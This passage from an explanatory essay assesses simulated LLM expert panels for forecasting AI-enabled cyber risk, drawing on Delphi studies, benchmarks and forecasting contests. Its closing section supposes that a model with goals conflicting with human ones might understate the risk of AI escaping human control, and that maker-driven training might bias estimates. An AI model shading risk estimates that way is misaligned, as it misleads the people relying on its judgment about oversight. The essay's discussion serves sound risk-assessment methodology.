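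The effect of removing evidence varied widely between benchmarks. When the models saw only numbers, without names or descriptions, the correlation fell to around zero or below on Cybench but was still about 0.82 on BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. On BountyBench, then, the models could achieve most of their original correlation from the pattern of the numbers. Simply taking the average score for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79.

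These tests mostly required the models to place an agent between others of known ability. In one rationale, a model estimated GPT-4o's score at around 30% because it was probably weaker than an agent that scored 38% and clearly stronger than one that scored 22.5%. There are no comparable cases with known results for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. The benchmark tests also used a single round, so they can't show whether the Delphi procedure improved the estimates.

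### What the profiles and rounds added

The profiles made little difference to the estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security experts with five identical superforecasters, estimates on the malware pilot's questions changed by an average of 3.0 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that the Delphi structure mattered more than the knowledge in the profiles. But the accuracy tests had no second round, so the accuracy is more likely to have come from the underlying model than from the Delphi structure or the profiles.

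Feedback mainly reduced disagreement between profiles of the same model. Their estimates differed by 2.4 points before feedback and by 0.5 afterwards, while the difference between models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4.

A question about the average ransom in SaferAI's ransomware study shows how this agreement can arise. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The human experts correctly took the question to be about victims who pay. In each model's panel, four of the five simulated members instead started near $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000.

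The fifth member of the Opus panel had read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After receiving a summary with the panel's mean of $254,000, it cut its estimate to $275,000 and explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The fifth GPT-5.1 member kept its answer and suggested that the others were mixing up two quantities. Lone dissenters in Seaver's human groups also switched about half the time, so replacing people with language models doesn't remove this fault. A clearer question did fix the misreading, and all ten first estimates for the least capable AI were then within 6% of $550,000.

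For questions about quantities, the choice of model mattered far more than the profiles. The table shows the median final estimates for criminals helped by the most capable AI in the study.

| Quantity | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attacks a year for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1, a 19-fold difference. Both models' rationales included the same limits on the number of attacks, such as law enforcement, so reading them would not have explained the gap.

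### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI had made its own comparison of simulated and human experts in December 2025, using five profiles on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mario Fritz co-wrote both papers, so they aren't fully independent. Murray and colleagues used only one round, because a second hadn't noticeably changed the quality of the estimates in early trials. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'.

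Where the simulated experts' estimates are lower than the human experts', the shortfalls compound when the organisers multiply the quantities. In some cases, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Organisers can't correct for this with a fixed factor, because Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the human experts for two of the same quantities.

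The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones. Human experts gave more weight to extreme losses when the question described a more capable AI, but the simulated experts did not. This is a serious weakness in a method for studying catastrophes.

The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which contradicted their instructions that the AI could do every task up to the one described. Murray and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded to how relevant each task was to the attack, or that the ranking of the tasks was wrong.

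In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the best AI of late 2025 reduced the expected harm. One cause was the reasoning in some rationales that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down. Another was that the models often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. For example, a baseline with a lowest value of 10, a peak of 40 and a highest value of 200 has a mean of about 62 under the formula SaferAI uses for quantities. If a simulated expert keeps the peak at 40 but gives a range of 30 to 50, the mean falls to 40 without any claim that AI reduces the quantity.

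### Why closeness to human answers proves little

In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5.0 percentage points from those of Group A, the more worried of the two human groups. The human groups were 16.6 points apart, so Lorenz and Fritz could say that the model was closer to a human panel than the two human panels were to each other. But the same figures imply that GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from Group B, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

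A language model that imitates experts perfectly can still be badly wrong. If a model had exactly reproduced the virologists' forecast for novices with language models in the laboratory trial, it would have looked excellent in a comparison with humans but missed the actual result by 35 points.

### One model with many profiles

Profiles of the same model are not independent judges, because they share everything the model learned in training. If the model learned something false about ransomware, a different job title in the instructions is unlikely to correct it. A panel of profiles can therefore start with a false consensus, meaning agreement that comes from the procedure and not from evidence, which human panels usually reach only after exchanging views.

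Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters using 2,368 economists' profiles. For inflation in the current year, the middle half of the simulated answers was typically a single number, while the middle half of the human answers spanned 0.2 percentage points. The simulated panel was about as accurate as the human one, but the spread of its answers did not indicate how wrong they might be. Leaving out the profiles made no measurable difference to accuracy, although Iadisernia and Camassa cite an American study in which profiles modelled on real forecasters did help. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) likewise found no benefit from telling models to act as superforecasters.

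Because language-model panellists cost little to add, a panel's estimate can easily look more precise than it is. With 1,000 profiles whose answers have a standard deviation of three points, the 95% margin of error is only 0.2 points. That margin reflects only the uncertainty about one model's average output, and switching to another model could change the result by much more.

Using models from several companies helps, but it is hard to say how much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 cited for human forecasters. The measure produces high values even for unrelated forecasts, so the 0.77 is not strong evidence that the models make the same mistakes. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast,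 so all the errors on a question include the same outcome. If two people independently picked random probabilities between 0% and 100%, and half the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75.

Comparing the forecasts themselves gives better evidence. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' forecasts on 113 questions and found that several leading models gave very similar probabilities. The best team of five forecasts drew on four different models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but removing it reduced performance the most because its forecasts resembled the others least. The researchers chose and scored the best team on the same questions, so the exact gains are uncertain.

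Discussion also seems to improve forecasts only when the panel members are different models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), exchanging forecasts improved accuracy by about 4% in mixed groups but not in groups of three copies of one model. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) also found that three copies did no better after deliberating than the average of their first answers. Another option is to give each member different evidence, which prevented herding in a study that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes.

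### What forecasting contests show

AI systems are now very good at short-term forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the larger number of bots didn't make up for the weaker ones among them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

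This removes one objection to simulated panels, that language models can't forecast. It doesn't show that the models can judge rare catastrophes, for the same reason that good short-term scores don't show that people can. A typical contest question was whether the messaging company Discord would announce plans for a stock market listing before July 2025. The scoring can also hide skill with small probabilities. Aitchison and colleagues raised every combined forecast below 5% to 5% before scoring it. Under that rule, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3% for human extinction from AI would both have been scored as 5%.

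### Reruns and assistance

The best reason to use simulated panels is that organisers can rerun them with one thing changed. Lorenz and Fritz spent $1.69 and five minutes on their GPT-5.1 version of the malware pilot. For a few dollars more, they could replace the 25% baseline with 10%, reverse the order of the exercises, or remove one piece of evidence at a time. Organisers could then see how sensitive the model is to each change and test the most important ones on people.

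A simulated panel can change its estimate in response to new evidence without changing it by the right amount. Lorenz and Fritz also simulated a panel on sea-level rise and gave it measurements made after the original study. The ice sheets' contribution had been 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres above the earlier trend, well within the measurement error. The panel's median projection for 2300 under high warming fell by 20%, from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. This may be because the earlier projection was based on faster melting than was measured, but Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the drop was justified.

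Organisers also can't remove some anchors, such as Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, from a model's training data, even if they leave them out of the briefing. A simulated panel on human extinction might therefore largely repeat the estimates of earlier human panels. Missing answers can still be a problem, because models sometimes refuse to respond. If they refuse questions about weapons more often than others, the missing answers won't be random. Once a company retires a model, organisers can no longer repeat the panel with the same members.

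Models are probably more useful as assistants to a human panel. They could test the questionnaire before the panel sees it. The ambiguity in the ransom question came up in the reasoning of all five GPT-5.1 members, so the organisers would have found it in a ten-minute trial and known to reword the question. Models could also write the strongest objection to each panel member's rationale. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes an experiment in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the assistant was told to be overconfident.

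If every member consults the same language model, the panel inherits the model's mistakes. Organisers should collect private estimates first, then show the model's arguments without its estimates, and give a randomly chosen part of the panel no AI assistance. They should also label any text the model wrote, since some members of the MIT panel seem to have mistaken AI-written summaries for experts' comments.

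### Asking AI about the risk from AI

AI companies' financial interest in the answer is a bigger problem for simulated panels than for human ones, because the companies train the models and that training influences what the models say about AI risk. This could lower or raise the panel's estimates, since a company may want its products to seem safe or powerful. Organisers of a human panel can limit how many company employees they invite, but if a simulated panel runs on one company's model, every member comes from that company.

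Organisers can check for the simplest form of this bias. In the benchmark tests, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 estimated the success of agents, including some built on their own makers' models. Researchers could test whether each model overrates or underrates its maker's agents relative to others, and whether the difference disappears when the names are hidden.

They have no such test for the question of whether AI will escape human control. A model whose goals conflict with human ones might give a low estimate for that reason, and similarly trained models might all do the same. Organisers who use simulated experts for this question should therefore report their answers separately and leave them out of the human panel's average.
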